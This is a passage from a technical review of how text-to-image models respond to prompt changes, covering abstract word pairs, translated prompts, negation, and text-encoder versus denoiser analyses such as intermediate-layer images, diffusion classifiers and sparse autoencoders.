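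One reason is that embeddings can separate two sets of images by any consistent difference, even one unrelated to the words. Suppose a model draws the same praying figure for "belief" and "faith", but always in blue for "belief" and in gold for "faith". The embeddings would separate the two sets perfectly, yet nobody could tell which colour goes with which word. Something like this may explain the result for NextStep-1.1, whose images rarely expressed the concept.

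The opposite can happen when a small detail identifies the word. Three images of "marriage" might show a wedding, an old couple on a bench and two hands with rings. Their embeddings would be far apart, and one might lie closer to an image of "family" than to the other two. A judge that recognizes the rings as a sign of marriage would still choose correctly. Qwen-Image's images of a single word did vary more than any other model's. But NextStep-1.1's varied almost as much, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

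Qwen-Image's result is odd in another way. The forced choice was right for 90.6 per cent of its images, but only 12.7 per cent of them passed as adequate. This could be partly because a picture can be a poor image of "anger" and still suit "anger" better than "hatred". The model may also have written the word into some pictures despite the instruction, which would give the judge the answer. Blurring any writing and repeating the forced choice would test this.

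Qwen-Image's 0.517 may also hide a real difference, because with only three images per word, ordinary leave-one-out classification scores below one half when nothing differs. Wang and colleagues treat the forced choice as their main measure. It better tests whether a viewer could recover the word, but it also depends on what the judge knows about both words. Embeddings are more useful for testing whether the model responds to the change of word at all.

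Accuracy on the forced choice was lowest for "oath" and "promise", at 0.472. The models drew raised hands, handshakes and contracts for both, so the pictures lacked the solemn, public side of an oath. Accuracy was 0.556 for "system" and "structure" and 0.583 for "custom" and "folklore". It was 1.000 for "marriage" and "family", because the models drew weddings for "marriage" and households for "family".

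Each of these figures comes from only 36 images, or six per model. A judge who guessed would often score anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.67, so the scores for the three hardest pairs are compatible with guessing, and their order could easily change in a repeat. A score near 0.5 also doesn't prove that a model has no separate concept of an oath. The model may link oaths with courts and ceremonies but produce a handshake when the prompt is just the one word. Comparing "people at an oath" with "people at a promise" would give the difference more opportunity to appear in the images. The English words are also translations, and the Chinese words may overlap in meaning more or less than they do.

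To judge whether an image was adequate, the researchers turned dictionary definitions into questions about what it should show. For "loyalty", an image should show a lasting relationship and continued support, but it doesn't need to include any particular object. A vision-language model answered each question with 0, 0.5 or 1, and an image passed if its weighted average was at least 0.6. On 90 images, these scores had a correlation of 0.362 with people's scores, while people's scores had a correlation of 0.622 with each other. The automatic scores are therefore better for comparing text-to-image models than for judging a single image.

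GPT-Image-2 produced the most adequate images and the least varied. For 112 of the 150 words in the full benchmark, both its images and the metaphors in them were more alike than is typical. It repeatedly drew "marriage" as wedding rings and hearts, and "freedom" as a bird in flight. Across the six models, average adequacy and average variety had a correlation of −0.886.

This affects how to interpret its high score for separation. If a model uses one fixed symbol for each word, any two words with different symbols separate cleanly, even if the symbols capture little of the difference in meaning. If the service rewrites prompts, the symbol may not come from the image model.

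For 31.3 per cent of words, NextStep-1.1 showed another kind of repetition, in which its images differed in style or composition but kept the same metaphor. Measuring only the distance between image embeddings would have overstated how many ways the model had of showing those words.

### One concept in several languages

Translating a prompt changes all its words but should preserve its meaning. Saxon and Wang (2023), in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, used translated prompts to test whether a model that can draw a dog when prompted in English can also draw one when prompted in Japanese. Their benchmark, CoCo-CroLa, covers 193 nouns for visible things in seven languages. Nine models each generated ten images per prompt, with prompts such as "a photograph of a dog".

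Their main measure, cross-consistency, compares the CLIP embeddings of the two sets of images. If a₁, …, a₁₀ are the embeddings for the translated word and b₁, …, b₁₀ those for the English word, then

cross-consistency = average of cos(aᵢ, bⱼ) over all 100 pairs

Self-consistency is the same average within one set of images. A third score compares the images of a word with images of other words in the same language, to detect models that draw nearly the same image for every word.

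The table gives the average cross-consistency, multiplied by 100. The English column compares English images with each other, so it is the within-prompt baseline.

| Model | English | Spanish | German | Indonesian | Chinese | Japanese | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E Mega | 81 | 65 | 64 | 51 | 29 | 32 | 28 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 76 | 54 | 51 | 37 | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| DALL-E 2 | 61 | 55 | 54 | 42 | 44 | 42 | 36 |
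| AltDiffusion | 64 | 59 | 49 | 43 | 55 | 55 | 38 |

The models have different English baselines, so similar scores in another language can mean different drops from English. Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 score almost the same in Spanish, but this is 22 points below the English score for Stable Diffusion 2 and only 6 points below it for DALL-E 2. DALL-E 2's images vary more even in English, so its Spanish images can't match the English ones as closely. AltDiffusion, which has a multilingual text encoder, did much better than the others in Chinese and Japanese.

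The failures took several forms. For the Japanese word for "dog", DALL-E Mini and DALL-E Mega, which are not part of OpenAI's own series, consistently drew people, as if the word had a different meaning. For "eye" in Hebrew, DALL-E 2 drew desert or Mediterranean scenery, and several models drew similar landscapes for other Hebrew words, apparently because they had linked the language to a place. In other cases the images had nothing in common. All these failures can give a low cross-consistency, so distinguishing them requires the other two scores and a look at the images.

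Saxon and Wang relied on machine translation and a multilingual dictionary, so some failures may be bad translations. CLIP may also introduce bias, because its training captions were mostly English. The models they tested are from 2022 or earlier.

Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested prompts whose language and meaning can conflict. The Finnish for "a photo of a German person", for example, should produce an image of a German, but the language may make the image look more Finnish. The researchers combined 171 national and cultural labels with three words for a person and three phrasings, and native speakers translated the prompts from English into 13 other languages. Seven models, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, generated an image for each prompt.

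Their score compares an image's embedding e with two averages. One is the average m of all images that should show the same culture, whatever the language. The other is the average s of all images from prompts in the same language, whatever the culture. Then

SoS score = cos(m, e) − cos(s, e)

Suppose the image generated from the Finnish prompt for a German person has a similarity of 0.80 with the average image of a German person and 0.85 with the average image from Finnish prompts. The score is 0.80 − 0.85 = −0.05, so the image reflects the prompt's language more than its meaning.

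AltDiffusion had an average score of 0.05, and the other six models had negative averages, down to −0.048 for SDXL. Differences between models and languages are more informative than the sign of a score, because zero isn't a natural boundary. The average "German" is an imprecise standard, since it includes images from prompts in which a model ignored the word "German".

Holtermann and colleagues also report that every model except AltDiffusion had a strong pull towards the language in at least two languages. But they call a pull "strong" if it falls in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so about a quarter of the combinations would count as strong even if every pull were weak. The finding therefore shows that the problem is spread over most of the models, but it doesn't show how large the problem is.

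The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. Three people of German, Indian and Chinese background looked at 450 images and chose which of five cultures fitted each best. The score matched the majority choice 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 78.2 per cent for a method that compares images with English captions. Without the English prompts, the new score matched slightly more often than the caption method, at 79.1 per cent compared with 76.3. It also doesn't depend on how well CLIP represents each language, since it only compares images with each other.

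The language of the prompt affected what the models drew. Finnish prompts often led to snowy forests, and more than 68 per cent of the images that one version of Stable Diffusion made from them contained trees. More than a fifth of the images Stable Diffusion 3 made from Amharic prompts had dry, sandy or bushy backgrounds. Kandinsky 3 drew butterflies and dreamlike scenes for several languages it hadn't learned well. These aren't national stereotypes, so a researcher with a fixed list of stereotypes would have missed them. A smaller test with houses instead of people gave similar scores, with a correlation of 0.876.

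Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite problem in *Where Culture Fades*. They found that models often produce culturally neutral or English-looking images for prompts in other languages, and they count this as a failure because they think an image should reflect the culture of the prompt's language. The two studies disagree partly about what a translation should preserve. The language is clearly irrelevant when the prompt names a German, but a Japanese speaker and an English speaker may well expect different food when they ask for "a breakfast". A test of harmless changes should therefore use prompts that specify the culture or ask for things that look much the same everywhere.

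The language of the prompt still affects how newer models rank. *UniGenBench++* (2025) compared 35 models in English and Chinese. The top two models kept the same ranks in both languages, but another model's rank differed by 20 places.

### Negation

A single "no" can reverse what a prompt asks for, and most models largely ignore it. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, paired prompts such as "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp". They generated about 152,000 pairs of images with each of three open models, using the same seed for both images of a pair. Three vision models then estimated how clearly each image showed the lamp. The sensitivity index is

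sensitivity = presence with the positive prompt − presence with the negated prompt

A perfect score would be 1. FLUX.2 scored 0.038, Qwen-Image-2512 scored 0.031 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.020. On a smaller set of prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09. The open models averaged 0.027 on the prompts given to GPT-Image-1.5, compared with 0.093 for GPT-Image-1.5.

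These numbers exaggerate how poorly the text-to-image models did. The vision models estimated the object's presence at only about 0.65 on average when the prompt asked for it, so the index could not have come near 1. One of the vision models, CLIP, hardly changed its estimate between the two prompts. The two images in a pair had a CLIP similarity of 0.93 to 0.96, but this proves little, because removing a lamp leaves most of a room unchanged.

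People's judgements are better evidence than automatic scoring. Nine annotators looked at images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 without seeing the prompts. They saw the excluded object in 87.3 per cent of the images from negated prompts. They counted 6.2 per cent of the pairs as clear successes, while the automatic scoring counted only 0.5 per cent. Cases in which the object appeared only when the prompt excluded it were rare (3 out of 600). The models therefore usually fail by drawing nearly the same picture for both prompts.

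Elfatairy and colleagues made the two prompts equally complex. "A red cup" and "a non-red cup" both name one object and one colour, and both require a cup in the image. They generated 211,200 images and checked them with object detectors and other vision tools. Nine of the 11 models did worse on the negated statement. FLUX.2-klein scored 72.8 per cent on the affirmative statement and 29.0 per cent on the negated one, while Janus-Pro-7B scored almost the same on both, at 55.2 and 54.8 per cent. Of all the statements that failed, 41.5 per cent failed because the image showed exactly what the prompt forbade.

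For colour, accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent to 31.3 per cent on the negated prompts. If "non-" had made no difference, the models would have drawn red cups 85 per cent of the time and passed at most 15 per cent of these prompts. The negation therefore had some effect, but much less than it should have.

A model can also pass without having learned negation. If it ignored the phrase "non-red", it would draw a cup in some ordinary colour and usually pass. Negated statements about depth did slightly better than positive ones, but more than half of the passes occurred only because the program couldn't determine which object was in front.

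A third prompt that leaves out the colour would help, as Elfatairy and colleagues suggest. The same control would work for the lamp. Suppose a lamp appears in 95 per cent of images for "a desk with a lamp", 30 per cent for "a desk" and 80 per cent for "a desk without a lamp". The word "without" then makes lamps somewhat rarer than "with" does, but a user who doesn't want a lamp would do better not to mention one.

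Leaving the word out doesn't help if the object belongs to the scene anyway. In *Negation without Confusion*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models can draw a room without bread but often fail to draw a bakery without bread, because bread and bakeries are so closely linked. The wording of the negation also seemed to matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, FLUX.1 scored 0.762 for prompts with "no" and 0.250 for prompts with "without", though some of this gap may come from the objects paired with each word. In *UniGenBench++*, negation was among the skills that a model's overall score predicted least well.

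Park and colleagues improved the results without retraining anything. They had a language model write prompts that describe the wanted scene in positive terms, such as a slip-on shoe with a smooth upper instead of "a shoe without laces", and other prompts that describe the unwanted object. They used both sets to adjust the text embedding, which raised FLUX.1's average score from 0.661 to 0.842. Since the denoiser had not changed, it could already draw many of these scenes when given a suitable embedding.

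## Compared with inspecting text embeddings and activations

When a model draws a lamp for both "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp", the text encoder may have erased the difference, or the denoiser may have ignored it. Comparing the text embeddings as well as the images helps to find out which. There are four possible combinations:

| Text embeddings | Images | What an investigator can conclude |
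|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The text encoder doesn't distinguish the prompts, so the denoiser can't either |
| Same | Different | Something else changed, such as the settings or a rewritten prompt, or the difference is due to chance |
| Different | Same | The denoiser doesn't act on the difference at these settings, or the comparison of images missed its effect |
| Different | Different | The change of wording affects the images, though perhaps not in the right way |

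CLIP converts text to lower case, so "a photo of Turkey" and "a photo of turkey" get the same embedding. It also cuts off long prompts, so two prompts that differ only after the cut get the same embedding. Otherwise, the embeddings of different prompts nearly always differ at least slightly, and the hard question is whether the denoiser can use the difference.

### What text embeddings are good for

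Embedding a prompt takes one pass through the text encoder, which is far less computation than generating an image. Comparing all 4,950 pairs among a hundred prompts takes a moment with embeddings, whereas the denoising distance would need nearly 3 hours. The same prompt always gives the same vectors, so there is no within-prompt variation and no need for a permutation test. The comparison also doesn't depend on a separate vision model, which might miss a difference.

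This makes embeddings useful for screening. A researcher can search thousands of rewordings for pairs that the encoder hardly distinguishes, and generate images only for those. If two embeddings are identical, the researcher doesn't need to generate images for that pair.

If two prompts' embeddings aren't identical, the distance between them is hard to interpret. There is no threshold above which the images begin to differ, and an encoder may record features of a sentence, such as its grammar, that don't affect the image.

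### Dogs, cats and guide dogs

Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, measured how far 30 words and phrases lie from "dog" among CLIP's text embeddings. For vectors of length 1, the distance d follows from the cosine similarity c:

d² = 2(1 − c)

It is 0 for identical vectors and about 1.41 for vectors at right angles. Some of the results are odd:

| Word or phrase | Distance from "dog" |
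|---|---|
| family dog | 0.397 |
| puppy | 0.419 |
| cat | 0.419 |
| pig | 0.466 |
| wolf | 0.503 |
| service dog | 0.533 |
| guide dog | 0.539 |
| hound | 0.570 |
| domestic cat | 0.598 |

In the text embeddings, "cat" is as close to "dog" as "puppy" is, and both "cat" and "pig" are closer to "dog" than "guide dog" is. Anyone who predicted a model's images from these distances would expect a pig to look more like a dog than a guide dog does.

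Phrasing explains part of this. "Cat" and "domestic cat" mean almost the same thing, but the extra word increases the distance to "dog" from 0.419 to 0.598. "Cat" and "pig" are short, common words like "dog", while "guide dog" is a two-word phrase, so it would be fairer to compare it with another, such as "pet cat". But phrasing can't explain everything, because "hound" is a single word and is still further from "dog" than "pig" is.

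Xue and colleagues wanted to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 to stop drawing a concept, including when the prompt uses a synonym, without damaging similar concepts. They tried two versions of the method, with the same training objective except for how they chose the related concepts. In one, they sampled random points around the target's embedding. In the other, a language model listed synonyms to remove and similar things to keep.

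For 20 kinds of object, a vision-language model still recognised the target in 26.7 per cent of images after training with the random points, and in 1.3 per cent after training with the lists. For synonyms that hadn't appeared in training, the figures were 62.4 and 26.3 per cent. The lists did slightly more damage to concepts that the model should have kept, which the vision-language model recognised in 79.6 per cent of images instead of 84.8. Closeness in CLIP's space was thus a poor guide to which prompts produce the same object. (A random point near "dog" needn't correspond to any phrase, so distances between real phrases might have done better.)

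### Choosing which vectors to compare

CLIP returns 77 vectors for a prompt, including one for each word or part of a word, one for a marker at the end of the text, and more for the padding. CLIP's training directly adjusts only the end marker's vector to match images, but the denoiser receives all 77.

Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024), in *Magnet*, tested which of these vectors carry colour into the image. They encoded prompts such as "a blue apple" with and without the colour, then swapped some vectors between the two versions. When they replaced the end marker and padding vectors with those from the prompt without the colour, Stable Diffusion drew realistic pictures but ignored unusual colours, even though the vector for the word "blue" was still there. Much of the colour information therefore seems to reach the denoiser through the end marker and the padding.

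A researcher who compared only the vectors for "apple" would therefore miss much of what affects the image. Comparing only the end markers is also risky. For "blue apple", the padding vectors became less similar to the end marker further along the sequence, and faster than for "red chair". Zhuang and colleagues suggest that these later vectors have lost part of the context. The distance between two prompts can depend on whether the researcher compares the end markers, averages all the vectors, or matches them position by position.

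### Reordered sentences

In SemVarBench, the benchmark of reordered sentences, Zhu and colleagues also measured how similar each model's text embeddings were for a sentence and its reordered versions, then checked how much the images changed.

Better separation in the text embeddings didn't lead to better separation in the images. PixArt and Kolors use large language models as text encoders, and these distinguished changes of meaning more clearly than FLUX.1's combination of CLIP and T5, whose embeddings changed very little. But on the effect score, which is near 1 when images follow changes of meaning but not harmless rewording, FLUX.1 got 0.10, PixArt 0.03 and Kolors 0.01.

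The encoders produced different embeddings for the reordered sentences, but the distances between embeddings didn't track meaning. The embeddings were more similar when the reordering changed the meaning than when it preserved it. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the sentences that kept their meaning often differed more in wording. Swapping "cat" and "mouse" leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, while making the sentence passive adds words and moves others. On this measure, "the mouse chasing the cat" could therefore appear closer in meaning to "the cat chasing the mouse" than "the mouse being chased by the cat" does.

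Training one component at a time hints at where the model loses the distinction. Zhu and colleagues trained either SDXL's denoiser or its text encoders on the same 981 captioned images. For colour, training the denoiser raised the effect score to 0.18, while training the encoders raised it only to 0.13, which suggests that the denoiser limited performance more. For absolute location, such as which side of the picture an object is on, training the denoiser raised the score from −0.05 to 0.02, and training the encoders left it unchanged. For height, both lowered the score, the encoders more so. The evidence is weak, because each category had at most 50 test items, with only one image per sentence.

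### Replacing the embedding

A more direct way to find out what the denoiser uses is to remove information from the embedding and see whether the images get worse. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 [schnell] and a 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2. The denoisers in all three models are transformers, networks in which every part of the input can exchange information with every other.

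A text encoder adjusts the vector for each word to fit the rest of the sentence. In "a red cube", the vector for "cube" may record that the cube is red. To remove this context, Spingarn and colleagues averaged the vectors that the encoder gives a word in many unrelated sentences. The average keeps only what the word contributes in every sentence. They then passed these averages to the denoiser in place of the real embedding, without retraining anything.

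They built three substitutes, each of which keeps more information than the one before:

1. **Word pieces.** Encoders split many words into pieces, such as "cu" and "be" for "cube". This substitute averages each piece over all the sentences that contain it. It can't distinguish "housework" from "workhouse", which consist of the same two pieces.

2. **Whole words.** This one averages a piece only over sentences in which it belongs to the same word. T5 splits about 32 per cent of the words in a standard set of captions, so the change affects many prompts.

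3. **Words with positions.** This one also requires the word to stand at the same place in the sentence. The average for "white" as the second word differs from the average for "white" as the sixth, because encoders mark each vector with its position.

Even the substitute with positions contains no information about how the prompt's words relate to each other. For "a white box on a black box", the denoiser has to infer which box is white from word order alone. In the examples that Spingarn and colleagues show, all three models did this correctly, and generated the opposite arrangement when the colours were swapped.

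In a larger test, the vision-language model Gemma-3 compared an image from each substitute with one from the full embedding. It first judged whether one image fitted the prompt significantly better and, if so, then chose which. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the substitute's image was not worse. The short prompts come from GenEval, which tests objects, colours, counts and positions. The long prompts come from DPG-Bench, a set of detailed descriptions.

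| Substitute | SD 3, short | FLUX.1, short | FLUX.2, short | SD 3, long | FLUX.1, long | FLUX.2, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces | 44 | 53 | 33 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| Whole words | 69 | 59 | 44 | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Words with positions | 69 | 74 | 67 | 47 | 57 | 42 |

Positions made no difference to Stable Diffusion 3 on short prompts, where there is often only one sensible way to combine the words. On long prompts they made a large difference to all three models, since a hundred words in no particular order could describe many scenes.

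These percentages make the substitutes look better than they are, because an image counts as "not worse" when both images are bad. On short prompts with Stable Diffusion 3, the full embedding won 31 per cent of comparisons outright and the substitute with positions won 27 per cent, which is nearly even. With FLUX.2, the full embedding won 33 per cent and the substitute only 3 per cent.

GenEval's own scoring, which checks whether the image contains what the prompt asked for, shows the same split between the models:

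| Model and embedding | Overall | Two objects | Colours on the right objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, full | 66.0 | 82.6 | 52.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, substitute | 63.9 | 77.5 | 49.8 |
| FLUX.1, full | 70.4 | 90.4 | 54.8 |
| FLUX.1, substitute | 70.7 | 88.8 | 55.1 |
| FLUX.2, full | 82.3 | 92.7 | 66.8 |
| FLUX.2, substitute | 71.3 | 58.9 | 49.5 |

FLUX.1 lost nothing overall. FLUX.2, the newest and best of the three, lost 11 points, and many more when the prompt named two objects. It takes its embeddings from Qwen3, a large language model, and seems to use some of the context they contain. The finding that word meanings and order are enough therefore holds well for two of the models on short prompts, but only partly for FLUX.2.

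People were less critical of the substitute than one might expect from these scores. Twenty-five people compared images for 30 prompts from GenEval and saw no significant difference in 60 per cent of cases. They preferred the image from the full embedding in 25 per cent and the one from the substitute in 14 per cent. Results were similar for 30 prompts from another collection, DrawBench.

The substitutes did badly when the prompt asked for written text. They were as good as or better than the full embedding in only 24 to 37 per cent of those comparisons. An encoder gives a word in quotation marks a different vector from the same word without them, and averaging loses this difference.

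The substitute with positions rarely worked in older models, many of which use a U-Net, a denoiser that shrinks the image grid in stages and then enlarges it again. On DrawBench, the substitute was at least as good in only 4 per cent of comparisons for SDXL and 0.2 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that U-Nets depend on the encoder to work out the structure of a sentence. To check this, they trained a small transformer and a small U-Net, both with the same T5 encoder, on 10,000 pictures of coloured shapes with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". The substitute was at least as good in 68 per cent of comparisons for the transformer and 26 per cent for the U-Net.

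The older models may also have failed for other reasons. Without context, a model should confuse which object is red but still be able to draw a dog, yet the images bore no relation to the prompts and looked much alike. The substitutes use the embedding of an empty prompt for the padding, which may remove information the models need, since Zhuang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion gets important information from its padding. The averaged vectors may also be too unlike anything these denoisers were trained on.

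The study shows that word meanings and order are often sufficient, but the denoiser might still use context when it is available. One small check suggests that FLUX.1 makes little use of it. For ten prompts, Spingarn and colleagues took each word's vector from a single unrelated sentence instead of averaging its vectors from many sentences. These vectors still contained the wrong context, but the images showed no visible change in meaning.

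Two images can also fit a prompt equally well but differ in everything the prompt leaves open. Testing whether the substitute evokes the same distribution of images as the full embedding would require generating at least 20 images from each and comparing the sets. If the sets matched, they would be a clear example of different embeddings evoking the same images, and would show that much of the distance between two full embeddings doesn't affect what such models generate.

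### Nouns, adjectives and verbs

Liu and Soatto compared Stable Diffusion's text encoder with its images, using pairs of single words that people had rated for similarity. The pairs came from RG65, which has 65 pairs of nouns, and SimLex-999, which has 999 pairs of nouns, adjectives and verbs. The table gives the rank correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100, for the text embeddings and the image-based distance.

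| Word pairs | Text encoder | Images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 (nouns) | 77.5 | 60.2 | −17.3 |
| SimLex adjectives | 40.6 | 34.0 | −6.6 |
| SimLex nouns | 42.8 | 30.0 | −12.8 |
| SimLex verbs | 10.3 | −14.3 | −24.6 |

Liu and Soatto conclude that the relations between nouns largely survive in the images, while those between adjectives and between verbs deteriorate. Their numbers support this for verbs but not for adjectives, which kept 84 per cent of the encoder's correlation, the most of any group. Nouns kept 78 per cent in RG65 and 70 per cent in SimLex. However, SimLex has only 111 pairs of adjectives, so adjectives might not rank above nouns in another set of words.

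Some of the decline may come from random error in the image-based distance, which varies with the seeds, whereas the text embeddings are exact. Random error in a measure lowers its correlation with anything else. If two runs of the image-based distance with new seeds correlated at 0.64, the error alone would multiply the correlation with human ratings by the square root of 0.64, or 0.8. This would lower the encoder's 42.8 for SimLex nouns to about 34, even if the denoiser had preserved every relation. Running the algorithm twice on the same words would show how much of the drop comes from error.

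Error can't turn a positive correlation negative, so something else must explain the negative correlation for verbs. The encoder was already poor at ordering them, and a bare verb such as "disappoint" is an unusual prompt for an image. Verbs with different meanings can also produce similar images. "Arrive" and "depart" are opposites, but both may produce a picture of a train at a platform. Prompts that describe short scenes, such as "a woman arriving" and "a woman departing", would test the verbs more fairly.

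On the STS-B sentences, the image-based distance agreed with human ratings better than CLIP's text embeddings did (70.3 compared with 65.5). The denoiser can combine the encoder's 77 vectors in ways that a simple distance between embeddings doesn't. Liu and Soatto treat the encoder's score as a ceiling because the denoiser can't recover a distinction that the encoder has lost, but this limits only the information available to the denoiser, not how well the image-based distance can correlate with human ratings.

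### Drawing the encoder's intermediate layers

A text encoder builds its embedding in layers, each revising the vectors from the one before. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) takes the vectors from an intermediate layer, applies the rescaling that the encoder normally applies to its final output, and gives the result to the denoiser. The image shows what the denoiser can generate from the prompt as encoded up to that layer.

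The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP-type encoder, and DeepFloyd, which has T5. Each model generated images from the output of every fourth encoder layer, with four seeds per prompt. People and GPT-4V answered questions about the images, such as whether a named object was present. The main results cover only prompts for which the last layer gave correct images.

In DeepFloyd, single objects usually appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and two objects with different colours only between 20 and 24. Relations between objects also appeared in later layers. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake with a cloud as decoration, layer 20 gave one with clouds for frosting, and the final layer put the cake on the cloud. The early layers seemed to contain the concepts without the relations between them.

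Common animals such as kangaroos appeared early, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, appeared late. With T5, the pictures tended to show some animal first, then a mammal, then the right species. With CLIP, the first recognisable picture was usually already close to the final animal.

The two encoders also handled sentences with two nouns differently. With CLIP, the noun that came first in the sentence more often appeared at an earlier layer, whatever its grammatical role. With T5, the noun on which the other depended grammatically was more likely to appear at an earlier layer. Comparing images would not reveal these patterns, because it uses only the finished embedding.

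An early layer may hold information even when the picture made from it is unrecognisable, because the denoiser was trained only on final-layer output. The order in which concepts appear therefore depends on both the encoder and what the denoiser can use. Both models have U-Nets, the kind of denoiser that failed when Spingarn and colleagues removed the context. With a transformer denoiser, pictures from much earlier layers might show the right relations.

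The last layer isn't always the best. Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, studied prompts that contradict the familiar appearance of a unique thing, such as "Glass Saturn" or "Knitted Mona Lisa". Stable Diffusion 3 often ignored the unusual attribute. They describe such an omission in the same terms as a comparison of evoked distributions. If A is the object and b the attribute, the model omits b when

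KL(p(x | A, b) ‖ p(x | A)) ≈ 0

or in other words when adding "glass" to "Saturn" hardly changes the images.

To recover the attribute, they added part of an early layer's output to the final embedding:

new embedding = final embedding + 0.2 × output of the first layer

They used this mixture only for the early denoising steps, which settle the overall layout, and then returned to the ordinary embedding. On 504 prompts about planets, landmarks and artworks, the average score for how well the image matched the prompt rose from 0.625 to 0.707 for Stable Diffusion 3, and from 0.596 to 0.621 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The largest gain was for landmarks made of odd materials, from 0.525 to 0.716 with Stable Diffusion 3. Early layers worked better than later ones on these prompts. Scores on ordinary prompts hardly changed.

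Won and colleagues explain the gain by the data processing inequality. The final embedding is computed from the earlier layers, so it can't contain more information about the prompt than they do. But it may contain just as much, because different prompts nearly always get different final embeddings, and in principle one could then recover the whole prompt from its embedding. A better explanation is that the final layers leave "glass" in a form that this denoiser uses too little. Won and colleagues' analysis of the encoder fits this, since it shows the vectors of different words becoming more alike in the later layers.

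Adding an early layer might also help simply because it disturbs the first denoising steps, before the usual Saturn takes shape. Adding the early layer of an unrelated prompt would test this. Either way, Stable Diffusion 3 drew a glass Saturn with the same denoiser once the embedding had changed. It would therefore have been a mistake to conclude that the model couldn't act on the word because it didn't do so in the original images.

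### Scoring pictures that the model didn't draw

A denoiser may also distinguish two prompts in situations that seldom arise when it generates images. Diffusion classifiers are a way to look for this. Alexander Li and colleagues showed in *Your Diffusion Model Is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) that a diffusion model can classify pictures it is given. The program adds noise to a picture x, has the denoiser predict that noise under each candidate caption y, and computes

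error(x, y) = average of ‖added noise − noise predicted with caption y‖²

over many noise levels and draws of noise. The caption with the lowest error wins. The calculation is closely related to the pointwise information that Kong and colleagues used for their heat maps.

This can reveal a distinction that rarely appears in generated images. Suppose a model shows a mouse chasing a cat in one of every 1,000 images for the prompt "a mouse chasing a cat", and in one of every 100,000 for "a cat chasing a mouse". Twenty images from each prompt would almost certainly show only cats chasing mice. The KL divergence from the first distribution to the second is also small, about 0.004. But a supplied picture of a mouse chasing a cat is 100 times as probable under the correct prompt as under the other, so an accurate classifier would easily choose the correct one.

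Liu and Soatto's distance and the diffusion classifier both run the same denoiser, but on different images. The distance uses half-finished images generated from the two prompts, so it reflects what the prompts usually evoke. With the classifier, the investigator chooses the images and can include scenes that the model almost never generates.

A single picture isn't enough, because one caption may give lower errors whatever the picture shows. It is better to use two pictures, x₁ and x₂, with their correct captions y₁ and y₂, and compute

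[error(x₁, y₂) − error(x₁, y₁)] + [error(x₂, y₁) − error(x₂, y₂)]

If one caption always lowers the error by the same amount, that advantage cancels out. A positive total means the denoiser does better with the right captions. Using the same noise for both captions makes the comparison more precise.

A model may recognize a distinction better than it draws it, but this isn't guaranteed. In Kong and colleagues' test with captions, Stable Diffusion 2.1 did no better than chance at telling left from right, so the test gave no sign of hidden knowledge of that distinction. Large objects also account for most of the error, so a classifier that relies on the error may miss a distinction that affects only a small part of the picture.

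If a photograph or drawing looks unlike anything the model generates, the denoiser's errors on it may have little to do with the caption. One remedy is to generate images from a longer prompt that works, such as "a giant mouse hunting a frightened cat", and score them with the two short prompts. If the denoiser distinguishes the short prompts on those images, the distinction reaches the denoiser but has too little influence on ordinary generation.

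### Looking for features inside the denoiser

A classifier shows whether the denoiser distinguishes two prompts, but researchers look at the activations to find out how. Individual activations are hard to interpret because one often responds to several unrelated things. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in one step.

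SDXL Turbo's denoiser takes in the prompt at 11 blocks of layers. Surkov and colleagues chose the four with the greatest effect on the image and recorded the change that each block made to the activations, for 1.5 million prompts. Each change covers a grid of 16 by 16 positions, which gave 384 million vectors per block. The autoencoder rewrites the vector at each position as a sum of a few features:

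change at position (i, j) ≈ Σ (strength of feature k at that position) × (direction of feature k)

Their best version has 5,120 features per block, of which at most 160 are active at any position. Each feature has a strength at every position, so one can map where in the picture it is active.

Researchers can also turn a feature up or down while the model generates an image, by adding or subtracting its direction at chosen positions. This can show whether the feature affects the image, which observing activations alone can't. For example, a feature that is active whenever there are stripes may cause them or merely accompany them. If adding it at the positions of a plain coat produces stripes, it can cause them.

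To measure such effects, Surkov and colleagues ran pairs of prompts with the same starting noise, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" instead of "pig". They found the animal's outline in both images and replaced some of the bunny's features inside it with features from the pig. The result combined visual traits of both animals. They did this for 296 pairs in nine categories, such as changes of object, colour, material, pose and background.

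Adjusting features allowed finer changes than adjusting individual neurons or whole activations. Features from one block were most effective for adding, removing or changing objects and details, and features from another for colour, background and style. Although the autoencoders were trained only on one-step generation, their features also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step process and in the original SDXL, which takes many more steps.

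These tests don't show whether the method can find distinctions that don't appear in the images, because Surkov and colleagues checked the pairs by hand and kept those in which both images matched their prompts. Testing this would require pairs such as "oath" and "promise", for which current models produce much the same images of handshakes and raised hands.

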